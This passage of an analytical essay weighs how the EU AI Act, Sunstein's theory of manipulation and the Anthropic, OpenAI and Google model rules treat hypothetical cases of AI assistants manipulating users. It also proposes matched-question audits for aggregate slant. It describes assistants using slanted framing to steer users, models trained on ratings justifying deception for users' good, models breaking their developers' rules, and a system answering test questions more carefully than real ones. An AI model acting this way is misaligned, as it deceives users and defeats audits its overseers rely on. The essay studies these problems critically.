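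The Act's wording favours the second reading, because it mentions a system's "effect" as well as its objective, and recital 29 says the harm need not be intentional. A system that learned harmful tactics from its users' ratings could therefore break the law even if no engineer intended that. But Privacy World may be right about manipulation that benefits the user, because the Act prohibits manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, regardless of intent.

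It is harder to decide whether the user in MOVING suffered significant harm, because the answer depends on whether she is judged by her old values or her new ones. The Act doesn't specify which to use, and a regulator would find it hard to prove psychological harm to someone who says she is happy. Her later endorsement could therefore protect the company, even though the law never mentions endorsement and the company's own system may have produced it.

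The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. HONEST ADVICE is clearly lawful persuasion, because the assistant used no manipulative or deceptive technique, even though the patient suffered significant harm.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. He describes manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice. Because this definition depends on how someone is influenced, the assistant in SMOKING violates the right even though it helps the user. Sunstein could still excuse the manipulation if the user's life were in serious danger, as with the manipulated spouse.

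He is more cautious about the law. A general legal right would be vague and could cover too much, and the law doesn't forbid every lie or cruelty either. He would begin with particular practices, especially those that take people's money without their clear consent, such as hidden fees. These are easy to identify, and hardly anyone defends them.

Such a law would not cover either of our cases as they stand. It might cover MOVING if a relocation firm had secretly paid for the slanted news and the user had then bought its services. Such a narrow law would miss many of the worst things an AI companion could do to someone, such as turning her against her family, because they need not cost her money.

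### What developers require of their own systems

AI companies can set stricter rules than the law does, because their rules cover only their own products and they can change rules that work badly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should avoid even white lies and false impressions created by selective framing of true statements. It may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These rules forbid what the assistant did in both cases.

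Anthropic adds a disclosure test. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. The test is a useful warning sign, but it depends on what Claude is comfortable with. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings often justified deceiving people by saying it was for their own good, and a model that believed this might be comfortable disclosing its influence. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether a person who depends on it would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is a form of hypothetical consent.

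In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should avoid steering users "with an agenda" and should help them make their own best decisions. The assistant in SMOKING could reply that its only agenda was the user's own, but OpenAI's honesty rules also forbid misleading users through false statements or deliberate omissions. A user can relax these rules by explicit instruction, so she could have asked the assistant to exaggerate the dangers of smoking. Her approval a year later does not relax them retroactively.

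Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead aims to prevent severe harm from the misuse of its most capable models. It defines a level of "harmful manipulation" that a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to judge that its safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider how widely it plans to release the model. Google calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

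Neither SMOKING nor MOVING would count under this framework, which assesses what a model can do rather than how it treats a particular user. Google DeepMind (2026) also measures how often its models use manipulative tactics, but the threshold depends on capability and expected harm. This approach lets Google act before anyone has suffered, but a slant that leaves millions of people slightly worse off might never look severe. Google has other policies for everyday use, so conduct that falls outside this framework isn't necessarily permitted.

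| Rule | What it tests | SMOKING | MOVING |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Method and harm together | Probably allowed | Depends on whether she suffered significant harm |
| Sunstein's moral right | Method | Violated, though danger to her life might justify it | Violated |
| Sunstein's first legal steps | Specific practices, mainly ones that cost people money | Not covered | Not covered unless someone took her money |
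| Anthropic | Method, with disclosure as a warning sign | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI | Method, though users can relax the honesty rules in advance | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google's framework | Capability and severe harm | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these rules makes an influence acceptable because the user later approves of it.

Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, mainly against their own developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on OpenAI's, but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. These models are old, and each was scored by a judge model from the same company, which may have been lenient. Even so, a model that breaks a rule in one conversation out of a thousand would break it very often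 if a billion people used it.

### A slant that no single conversation reveals

Most of these rules apply to individual conversations, and a system could follow them in every conversation and still favour one choice overall. No answer about emigration can mention everything relevant, so an assistant might reasonably mention the better weather to one user and the higher salaries to another. But if it omits loneliness from 90 per cent of its answers about leaving home and omits boredom from only 10 per cent of its answers about staying, it is steering people abroad, and no user could discover this from her own conversations.

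Auditors could look for such a slant with matched questions. They could invent a thousand users who live in Lisbon and are thinking of moving to Toronto, and another thousand with the same ages, jobs and family ties who live in Toronto and are thinking of moving to Lisbon. If the assistant encourages both groups to move, it probably favours moving in general. If it encourages only the first group, it may favour Toronto, though it may also be responding to real differences between the cities, so the auditors would have to check whether the evidence supports its advice.

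This test checks only whether the assistant treats similar cases alike, so it requires no view about whether people should emigrate. It also doesn't rely on people's later approval, which a successful slant would increase. But the test can detect only a slant that someone has thought to look for, and a system that recognises test questions might answer them more carefully than real ones.

### The danger of rules that are too broad

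A rule against every influence other than rational persuasion would prevent even a fitness app from cheering people on. Under a vague rule, a company that risks losing 7 per cent of its turnover might tell its assistant never to recommend anything, and the user in SMOKING would get no help. To limit the problem, Recital 29 of the AI Act protects lawful medical treatment, including treatment given with the patient's explicit consent, and ordinary lawful advertising.

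A more serious worry is that officials will blame manipulation for choices they dislike. A government that wants fewer people to emigrate might learn that many emigrants consulted an AI assistant, and announce that the assistant manipulated them. If the emigrants replied that they were happy abroad, the government could answer that the assistant had produced their happiness too. We used the same reasoning to discount the user's approval in MOVING, and a government could use it to dismiss almost anyone. Similarly, ministers who lose a referendum could cite the debating experiments, in which 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model. They might not mention that the researchers had told the models to persuade people with information.

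The best protection is to require evidence about the method. Officials should have to identify the false figure, the hidden sponsor or the one-sided selection of facts, and should not be allowed to infer manipulation from what people chose or how they feel about it now. The record provides that evidence in MOVING but would contain none in HONEST ADVICE. A harm test gives officials more room to impose their own values, because they must decide whether a life abroad is worse than a life at home. Article 5 limits this danger by requiring a manipulative or deceptive technique as well as harm.

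Rules about accuracy can also be abused, because someone has to decide what is accurate. Some conspiracies are real, and a government involved in one would want AI systems to deny it. When regulators find that a system misled people, they should therefore publish their evidence, and companies and users should be able to challenge the finding in court. Government chatbots should have to follow the same rules.

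Without public rules, the companies that build persuasive AI systems would still have this power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that these companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could make that decision privately, change it overnight and never tell its users.
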